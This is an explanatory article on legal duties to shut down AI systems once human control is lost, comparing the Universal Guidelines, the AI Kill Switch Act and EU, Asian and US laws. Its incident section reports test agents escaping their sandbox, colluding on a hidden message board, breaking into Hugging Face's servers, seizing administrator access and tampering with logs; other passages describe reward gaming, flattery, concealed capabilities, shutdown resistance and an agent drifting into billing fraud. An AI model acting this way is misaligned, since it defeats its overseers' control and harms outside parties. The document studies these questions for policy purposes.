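# Mandatory shutdown of AI systems when human control is lost

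## The legal duty to shut down AI that humans no longer control

A shutdown mandate is a legal rule that obliges someone to keep an AI system stoppable, or to stop it, in stated circumstances. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* ends with an early and widely endorsed version of such a rule. A coalition of civil society groups and experts released the guidelines, a list of twelve principles, in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Under the twelfth principle, the Termination Obligation, any institution that has set up an AI system has "an affirmative obligation" to terminate it once "human control of the system is no longer possible". The principle contains little else. "Affirmative" is a legal term meaning that the institution must act without waiting for a regulator or a court.

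The Guidelines are not legally binding. Their drafters asked governments to adopt them in national law and international agreements, and in the same autumn EPIC (2018), the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, urged US senators to do so. EPIC had founded The Public Voice in 1996 to involve the public in decisions about the future of the internet, according to Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Most of the other principles reflect EPIC's background in privacy and resemble data protection law. They include a right to know the basis of an automated decision, duties of accuracy and data quality, and a ban on secret profiling.

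Accounts of the authorship differ slightly. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018), a notice from the weeks before the release, credits the proposal to Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president. In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) say only that they "helped develop" the text with computer scientists and legal experts. The coalition launched it at the international conference of data protection commissioners, with the backing of Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

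By December 2018, EPIC had counted more than 230 experts and 60 organisations as endorsers. The list in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) includes the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Federation of American Scientists and the European consumer organisation BEUC, as well as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone could sign, and the list also includes an organisation in Fiji whose name is a string of random characters. More importantly, each endorser signed all twelve principles at once, so the count is weak evidence of support for the Termination Obligation in particular.

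The Public Voice explains the obligation in three sentences of an explanatory memorandum. It calls the obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system", presumes that systems must remain within human control, and concludes that an institution should terminate a system for which this is no longer possible. This is more a premise than an argument, and the memorandum does not weigh the harm a runaway system might do against what people would lose if the system stopped. The rest of the Guidelines supports a fuller argument. The Guidelines give primary responsibility to the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI, and an institution cannot answer for the decisions of a system it does not control, so it may not keep running one.

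The drafters meant the duty to apply widely. The memorandum limits the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights, but it assumes only "some degree of automated decision-making", and "institution" covers both public and private bodies. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg mention power grid controllers and semi-autonomous weapons. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), submitted to the US National Science Foundation three days after the release, extends the duty to decision-support systems, which would include a program that only scores defendants for a judge. It is not obvious what losing control of such a program would look like. EPIC acknowledged part of this problem when it told the foundation that researchers still had to develop assessment tools "to determine loss of autonomy".

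Read literally, the trigger (the event that activates the duty) makes the duty impossible to perform, because nobody can switch off a system once no human control of any kind remains. The obligation makes sense only if the power to stop a system can outlast the power to steer it, as a driver whose steering fails may still have brakes. The Public Voice's draft of 9 October 2018 avoided this problem by requiring an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system", so the duty applied before control was lost, on the basis of a forecast. The memorandum gives no reason for the change. The German version, The Public Voice's *Allgemeine Richtlinien für die künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), uses a third trigger, control that is no longer assured ("nicht länger gewährleistet"). This may only be a translator's choice, since the German memorandum keeps "no longer possible". The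 wording would still matter in court, because an operator who expects to lose control of a system next week but can control it today would have to stop it under the draft and could keep running it under the final English text.

### Three rules under one name

Journalists and politicians loosely call nearly all of this a "kill switch". Fortune (2024) used the term for a promise AI companies made at a summit in Seoul to halt development of their most advanced models in certain conditions. That promise was a voluntary policy about future work and involved no actual switch. ControlAI, which campaigns for a kill switch, describes it in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* as less a physical switch than a set of safety procedures. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate it, what it would do and when that would be justified.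 Some of the confusion comes from treating three different rules as one.

A law may require a *shutdown capability*, meaning the technical and organisational ability to stop a system, to be in place before anything goes wrong. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). An inspector could check compliance by asking for a demonstration, without waiting for an emergency.

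A *termination duty* is an operator's obligation to stop a system once a stated condition is met. The Termination Obligation is a pure example because nobody orders the shutdown. It depends on the operator noticing and admitting that the condition has been met, even though the operator may well lose its main source of income as a result.

A *shutdown order* is a command from a public authority to slow, suspend or stop a particular AI system. Advisers to the state of California recommended such a power in a 2026 report. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not deal with it. The order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

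A legislature can enact any of these without the others, though the results may be odd. A company might maintain a well-tested off switch but have no duty to use it. A termination duty or a shutdown order achieves little if the company has never built the means to comply. This is presumably why the AI Kill Switch Act combines the off-switch requirement with an emergency power for the Department of Homeland Security. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that power in its subheading.

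### A hosted model and its parts

Suppose a company has trained an AI model and sells access to it over the internet. One customer, a hospital's billing office, sends insurance claims to the company's servers and gets back a list of the ones that probably contain mistakes.

The *model* is the program that turns the claims into the list. The company trained this program instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusted the program against a large body of data until its outputs were good enough. This produced the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, which the company stores as files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough hardware can run the model, even without the company's approval. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called *inference*, and the company's servers do it each time the billing office sends a batch.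 If the company halts inference on every server it uses, the hospital gets no more lists, but the weights are still on disk and the company could restart the service the same afternoon.

The same model may also draft contracts and write software for thousands of other customers. If it is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it is a *frontier model*. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually use the computing power or money that went into training. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the company stops the whole model because one customer's use of it has become dangerous, the hospital also loses its billing checks.

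So far the model only answers questions. Now the billing office gives it a login to the claims system and lets it correct and resubmit claims, while a clerk checks on it once a week. It has become an *agent*, an AI system that acts through tools such as code, browsers and accounts, with limited human involvement. Switching off an agent is more complicated because the claims it has already altered stay altered, and a script it started on the hospital's own computers may keep running after the company's servers shut down.

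The billing office can check how often the model is right by comparing the model's lists with the insurers' eventual decisions. But it may well be that nobody at the hospital or the company can follow why the model flagged one claim and passed another that looks just like it. If so, the system is *opaque*, meaning that people can observe and test its outputs but cannot follow its reasons for them. The Guidelines use the word more broadly, criticizing "entirely opaque" techniques that leave individuals unaware whether a decision was accurate, fair or even about them. A patient can be in that position simply because the hospital keeps its methods to itself. Disclosing those methods would solve the patient's problem, but it would not make the billing model's reasons any easier to follow.

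### Why 2026, and what is in dispute

For some years after 2018, the duty to terminate was discussed mostly by people who write AI principles. In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed cybersecurity specialists, an interviewer asked President Trump whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, and he answered "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The US government issued an export-control directive to Anthropic in June. In July, news emerged that an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and two days later the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House.

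People disagree about whether shutdown mandates can work at all. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a scenario it attributes to the bill's supporters, in which an AI system has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its controllers. The writer regards this as science fiction. Even if the scenario is taken at face value, it is a problem for the supporters, because a legal duty to shut down the system accomplishes nothing if the controllers are locked out and have no other way to cut it off.

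The California report is far more favorable to the idea, but it acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. It recommends regular tests by independent specialists to make sure that advanced models cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other machines. The company in the example can certainly stop its own servers, but it may not be able to reach a copy of the weights on someone else's, or halt an agent that is working to avoid being halted. Whether it can is an engineering question, and a statute that assumes it can may require something no company can do.

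The other dispute is over what a shutdown mandate would forbid. Some AI systems are valuable because they find patterns that no human expert can follow. The billing model, for example, might catch a type of error that no auditor had thought to look for, but be unable to give a reason an auditor would recognise. If "human control" requires someone to understand why a system does what it does, such a system is out of control from its first day, and a duty to terminate would outlaw it however well it performed. The billing model would meet a definition that requires only that people can direct, correct and stop it.

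As worded, the Termination Obligation does not address whether humans understand a system. The Right to Transparency, the first of the twelve principles, does, because it entitles individuals to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome" of an AI decision about them. The drafters conceded in the memorandum that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but maintained that an explanation must still be possible. Read strictly, that demand could rule out an opaque system even while its operators fully control it. Critics who worry that opaque systems will be prohibited may therefore have more reason to object to a duty to explain than to a duty to shut down, unless a legislature defines the shutdown duty to include explainability.

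## What counts as losing human control

Whether a shutdown duty applies to opaque systems depends on what the law means by "control". People use the word for at least four abilities: stopping a system, getting it to follow instructions, predicting what it will do, and understanding why it does it. People can lose any one of these and keep the other three.

### Four abilities

Once the author of a simple spam filter has posted it online for anyone to copy, nobody can stop all the copies, even though the author understands every rule in it and can predict what it will block, and each user can adjust their own copy.

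Suppose a hospital's billing agent keeps resubmitting claims under ten dollars after a clerk has told it not to. The clerk knows it will do so again tomorrow. The vendor knows that this happens because training rewarded the agent for every claim an insurer paid. The hospital can revoke the agent's login at any time and lacks only the ability to direct the agent on these claims.

A tax office that picks returns to audit at random cannot predict which ones its program will choose, and doesn't want to. Its staff know exactly how the draw works, decide how many returns to audit, and can halt the program. The hospital's opaque billing model is the reverse case, since the hospital lacks only an understanding of why the model produces its results.

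People are less able to understand AI systems than to predict, stop or direct them. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the techniques meant to explain a model's inner workings depend on major simplifying assumptions. A law that made understanding part of control would therefore treat every large general-purpose model, as well as the billing model, as out of human control. Prediction is a demanding standard too, since developers cannot always foresee what behaviours a new model will develop in training. A workable definition therefore has to rest mainly on whether people can stop and direct the system.

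People can direct a machine to varying degrees. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained human control with the example of a walking robot. The person in charge is content to let the robot choose where each foot lands, as long as this doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. Greene expected open-ended work to be much harder to delegate. Someone who tells an assistant to solve a problem assumes, without writing it down, that the assistant won't break the law or spend all the company's money on it.

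Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people have already given up meaningful control of processes such as algorithmic trading because they cannot react quickly enough. A trading firm can still choose the strategy and switch the program off overnight, but it cannot step in during the fraction of a second a bad trade takes.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of "meaningful human control", with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They wanted to explain why having a person beside the machine, ready to press a button, isn't enough, and they set two conditions for meaningful control.

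*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The billing agent meets this condition only if it leaves a claim alone when the hospital has a good reason to, such as a dispute by the patient. *Tracing* means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

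A clerk who approves forty changes a week without reading them would not satisfy the tracing condition, and such clerks are probably common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

On this account, a working off switch does not guarantee control, and an opaque system can still be under control. The responsible person has to understand the system's abilities and likely effects, but not why it produces each output. The account is less promising as a legal trigger, because both conditions come in degrees and a court would have to decide whose reasons were relevant.

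### When the duty should begin

Under the final wording of the Termination Obligation, the duty begins too late for anyone to perform it. The earlier draft by The Public Voice relied on a forecast instead ("if it will lose control"), but an institution almost never knows that it will lose control. It may believe there is a five per cent chance of this happening within the year, and the draft doesn't specify whether that is enough to trigger the duty. The duty would cover nearly every capable agent if any chance were enough, and would hardly ever apply in time if the institution had to be certain.

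The two texts also differ on whose control counts. In the draft it is the institution's own control, while The Public Voice refers in the final version to "human control". Suppose thieves copy a company's model weights and run the model on their own machines. The company has lost control of that copy, so the draft applies. The thieves are human and control it perfectly well, so the final version does not. (In practice neither would achieve much, since the company has no way to terminate the stolen copy.)

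A workable trigger must be something people can observe while they can still act. It could be a failure of reliability, such as a system ignoring one command to stop even though it has obeyed others. It could also be a warning sign, such as a system copying itself or resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to research that tracks these precursors of lost control. It treats the results so far as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

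A law that relies on warning signs will stop some systems that would never have escaped human control. This is reasonable when the interruption is brief and causes little loss, but much less clearly so when a hospital depends on the system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The pending *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) addresses the timing problem by listing four kinds of "covered incident". The government may issue a shutdown order once it determines that such an incident has occurred. Only one of the four kinds requires that anyone has come to harm.

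Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction is a covered incident. The clause does not specify who does the interfering, so it would seem to cover an employee who quietly reconnects the servers as well as an agent that changes its own permissions. This makes sense if the aim is to ensure that shutdown works.

The harm clause covers conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds apply only to this clause. It is probably the easiest clause to prove and the least useful for prevention, because it applies only after the deaths or losses have occurred.

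Human control also counts as lost if an AI system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can often prove a hidden action from computer logs. A hidden capability is harder to prove, because a model that does badly on a test may be holding back or may lack the ability. A hidden intention would be harder still to prove when nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

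The remaining kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four illustrations:

- the system behaves contrary to instructions where critical infrastructure or something else of high stakes is involved;
- it alters operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- it subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
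- it gains unauthorised access to its own model weights, which might allow it to copy itself to a machine its developer does not control.

This list begins with "including", so it is not exhaustive. On a literal reading, even a trivial unintended goal is enough to meet the definition.

The bill is also unclear about cases where the developer and the operator want different things. If a criminal operator tells a model to empty other people's bank accounts, the model pursues a goal that the operator intended but the developer did not. A court would have to decide whether such misuse counts as a loss of control under the bill. The bill does not define "goal" either. Nobody can look up a goal in the model weights, so people have to infer it from the system's behavior and any reasoning it writes down.

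None of these clauses requires anyone to predict or understand a system. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came closer to requiring this. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition. Much of it resembles the House bill's list, but it ends with a catch-all that the House bill lacks, for a system that "behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

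### The European code and the International AI Safety Report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and an off switch that works nine times in ten may not count as reliable. The code lists poor explainability separately, as a possible source of risk, so opacity alone does not count as loss of control.

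This definition sets no minimum level of harm. It can be this broad because it describes a risk that developers must assess and reduce, and does not require them to switch anything off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for far worse scenarios, in which nobody controls the AI systems any more and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it restricts the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The previous edition of the safety report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred to systems with "no clear path to regaining control" and described such scenarios as hypothetical. Both definitions are sensible for studying catastrophes, but using either to trigger a termination duty would repeat the mistake in the Universal Guidelines, because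 operators would not have to act until acting had become ruinous or impossible.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that the European definition and the report's 2025 definition differ in which outcomes they cover and how soon those outcomes might happen. Definitions from other industries were little help. In aviation, for example, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flight path, which a pilot may well correct. The researchers worry that officials without a shared definition will raise alarms over minor events, and that the public will then dismiss the whole danger as speculative.

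One proposal grades events by their severity and how hard they are to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction, so no law could do anything about it once it had happened. These grades would suit a shutdown law because the required response could vary with them. A company might have to correct and report a deviation, but stop the whole system only when a bounded loss of control was under way or close.

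### Hard cases

The table applies four definitions to four cases, using the most natural reading of each definition. It does not account for the bill's thresholds for company revenue and computing cost.

| Case | Universal Guidelines, final text | EU code | International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that games its reward | No | Arguably | No | Yes, read literally |
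| Trading program with a bug, stopped within the hour | No | Probably not | No | Only if the damage reaches $100 million |
| Agent that drifts step by step | No | Yes, once corrections stop working reliably | No | Yes, but from no clear date |
| Hugging Face incident | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless the exclusion for testing applies |

The chatbot's problem begins in training, when developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to score higher. A model can learn to earn a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

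Suppose a chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to flatter them. Its developer did not intend that goal, so under the literal wording of the bill the chatbot is in a "loss-of-control scenario", even though the company can still retrain it or switch it off. A shutdown is unlikely because the bill requires any order to be proportionate, but the definition is still too wide if it depends on officials' restraint to exclude flattery.

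In the trading case, a program with a misplaced decimal point offers shares at a tenth of their price for forty minutes, until the staff switch it off. The program ran exactly as written, so it would be odd to say it was pursuing a goal of its own. That leaves the clause about harm, which also covers bugs. But a court might still have to decide what counts as "economic damages", because the buyers gained much of what the firm lost. The bill probably wouldn't cover most trading programs anyway, since it applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.

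The drifting agent is the hardest of the invented cases. The billing agent starts by correcting misspelt names, and after a month it is correcting procedure codes. Later it chooses whichever of two plausible codes pays better, and by the end of the year it is billing for treatments that no patient received. Each change is small, and the clerk approves the early ones.

No definition identifies the day the hospital lost control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does cover the situation, because its definition includes people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining it. Drift is a further problem for the House bill, because a hospital that approved the first fifty steps may be said to have intended them. Requiring operators to write down at the start what an agent may do would help, because an auditor could then compare the agent's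 logs with that list instead of with last week's behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and by 11 July they were running code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

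An inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping dangerous systems, reports that about 700 of them joined the attack.

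Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing its source. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's network, and OpenAI began to halt the test runs. On 20 July it linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it announced this the next day. Hugging Face had been able to stop the activity only on its own systems. In the meantime, according to OpenAI, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

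OpenAI had lost the ability to direct these agents, and it had not predicted what they would do. Tracking, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, had also failed. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued. OpenAI could apparently have halted the test runs at any time, since it was running them, but for most of July it did not know there was anything to stop. The final text of the Universal Guidelines would not have required OpenAI to do anything, because human control remained possible throughout.

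A trigger based on warning signs might have worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several in the weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. They had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed. A termination duty would have helped only if the people who saw the signs also had to report them to someone with authority to stop the tests.

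The incident also shows why the phrase "unintended goal" can be hard to apply. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If these accounts are right, OpenAI had set the goal itself and only the means were unintended, so a company lawyer could argue that no loss-of-control scenario had taken place.

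By late August the evidence looked different. OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. According to Perez, the METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at understanding how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

The later explanation came more than five weeks after the first. If officials must establish a system's goal before they can order anyone to stop it, they may be too late. They could apply the bill's separate clause on concealment more quickly, because it can rest on what a system did. In this case, Greenblatt mentions that agents tried to tamper with logs.

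### Whether the bill would have covered it

Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, cited the hack as a reason to pass the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind.

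The exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report an incident each time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. But it is hard to define where a test ends. OpenAI could say that the whole episode took place during an evaluation. The government could answer that Hugging Face's live servers were never part of an evaluation, and that a test environment stops being a controlled environment once the agents have left it.

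The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the bill's wording weakens it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment. It does not define "other structured testing", which therefore seems to include testing outside a controlled environment. OpenAI would have at least a respectable argument that the attack was exempt.

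The bill may fit the earlier, less harmful events better, because the agents first exchanged unauthorised messages and reached the internet during training runs rather than testing.

The restriction to technology offered to third parties is less of an obstacle. The bill covers a company only if it operates a sufficiently large AI system, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI presumably qualifies because of its commercial models, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

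The bill defines "covered technology" only by the cost of computing, so the prototype may count, particularly since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer could still argue from the definition of "covered entity" that the bill's duties apply to a model only once it is on offer. That argument might not have fully exempted OpenAI in this case, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, on a smaller scale. The bill would not cover a company that kept all its large models in house, however capable they were.

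The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap without a new law, since the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year. The secretary has no such power over "covered incident", so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for testing, for instance to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

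## What laws and bills require

No American law on AI required OpenAI to halt its agents in July 2026, and few laws anywhere would have. Perez examined forty statutes, technical standards and company policies that govern AI, with statutes from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it.

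That count slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with the narrow problem of users in distress. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. All seven binding requirements are among the remaining fifteen. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule requiring the state to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle. His list also omits Montana's Right to Compute Act, which deals with AI in critical infrastructure.

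Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, the older of two Korean acts, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four suspend a service, block a flow of content or end a customer's licence, and the system itself may keep running elsewhere.

The table sorts the seven laws and the main American proposals by the three kinds of rule, with their status in early December 2026.

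| Instrument | Shutdown capability | Termination duty | Shutdown order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Stop function in high-risk systems | Users' organisations suspend use on signs of risk | Withdrawal or recall from the market | Enacted; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Recommended only | None | Any central agency head, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
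| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Not expressly required | None | Minister, to end a violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | None | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall after a serious incident | State agencies, after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | None | Providers stop illegal content | Regulators suspend the service | In force since August 2023 |
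| China, human-like AI measures | None | Providers limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat | Regulators stop the service | In force since July 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | None | Customers stop using a system after losing their licence | Court injunction | Operative since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Full shutdown of large models | Developers set their own conditions | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
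| AI Kill Switch Act | Four separate abilities | None | Homeland security secretary, after a covered incident | Pending in a House subcommittee |
| California report of November 2026 | Demonstrated ability to shut down | Companies act first | State officials, on evidence of an imminent threat | Recommendation |

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Suppliers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A hospital billing model that doesn't decide who gets treatment or insurance probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor would not need to add a stop function.

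Article 14 of the EU AI Act is not yet binding. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

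Article 26(5), which takes effect on the same dates, is the closest EU law comes to the Termination Obligation. The "deployer", the organisation that uses a high-risk system, must suspend use once it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty applies at a much earlier stage than the one in the Universal Guidelines, because it does not require a loss of control.

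However, the duty covers only the deployer's own use, so if one bank suspends a credit-scoring system, every other bank can go on using it. Perez adds that the supplier writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks that remain when staff follow them. A breach of either article can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

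European officials also have powers that resemble shutdown orders, although lawmakers modelled them on the rules for defective products. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and can give it at most 15 working days to do so. "Recall" includes disabling a system that customers already use. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But no official may operate the stop function that Article 14 requires. Perez found that the Act's chain of notifications does not oblige anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

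The EU AI Act can shift duties related to stopping an AI system to a company less able to perform them. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system normally takes over the supplier's duties, including these, but the company that trained the model may still run it. That company must then give the new supplier reasonable technical access and assistance. However, lawmakers wrote this requirement with certification in mind, and an emergency shutdown may need faster help.

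### Emergency powers in Asia

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user shut down a system if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The same act lets the science minister recommend building a means of shutdown, but doesn't require anyone to build one. A company that never built an off switch might even argue that lacking one is good cause for not shutting its system down. Perez doubts that the shutdown power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no dedicated institution supports it. Korea's newer AI act lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that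 funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law is the most complete national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act.

A temporary provision goes further than the law's permanent power over new systems, which depends on an incident. Owners of systems already running when the law took effect on 1 March 2026 have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state can suspend or terminate such a system if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

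China's rules are mainly about information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI, which cover services such as companion chatbots, are closer to a safety rule. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the relevant records. The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) even in cases involving harm to someone's life or health.

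### What American law leaves out

The only binding American rule in the survey that requires an AI system to be stopped concerns labelling. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses out its image generator must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out that the customer has altered the generator so that it can no longer mark its pictures as AI-made. That customer must stop using the generator, but other customers can keep using their copies.

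California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027, cover far graver events but only require developers of frontier models to report them. These critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

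A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 pointed out that the bill would require developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, but not to maintain that ability.

A much narrower Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, also failed in 2026. It covered companion chatbots whose users showed signs of crisis. If a user showed a second credible sign within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user had written. This would have been a proper termination duty because someone could have observed the trigger in time, though the moderator would have worked for the operator.

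Federal policy does not require AI systems to be shut down when human control is lost. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to new models before release. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a system. When the government forced a model offline in June, it used export controls.

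The companies' own policies focus on unreleased models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit to delaying or halting development or deployment under certain conditions, but Perez found no provision in their policies for stopping a model already in use. A halt may also cover only part of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

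### Missing steps

An agent may rely on one firm's model, a second firm's software and a third firm's servers. According to Perez, none of the laws in force requires such firms to coordinate a shutdown or specifies which part to stop first. None covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The laws also do not specify what would justify restarting a system.

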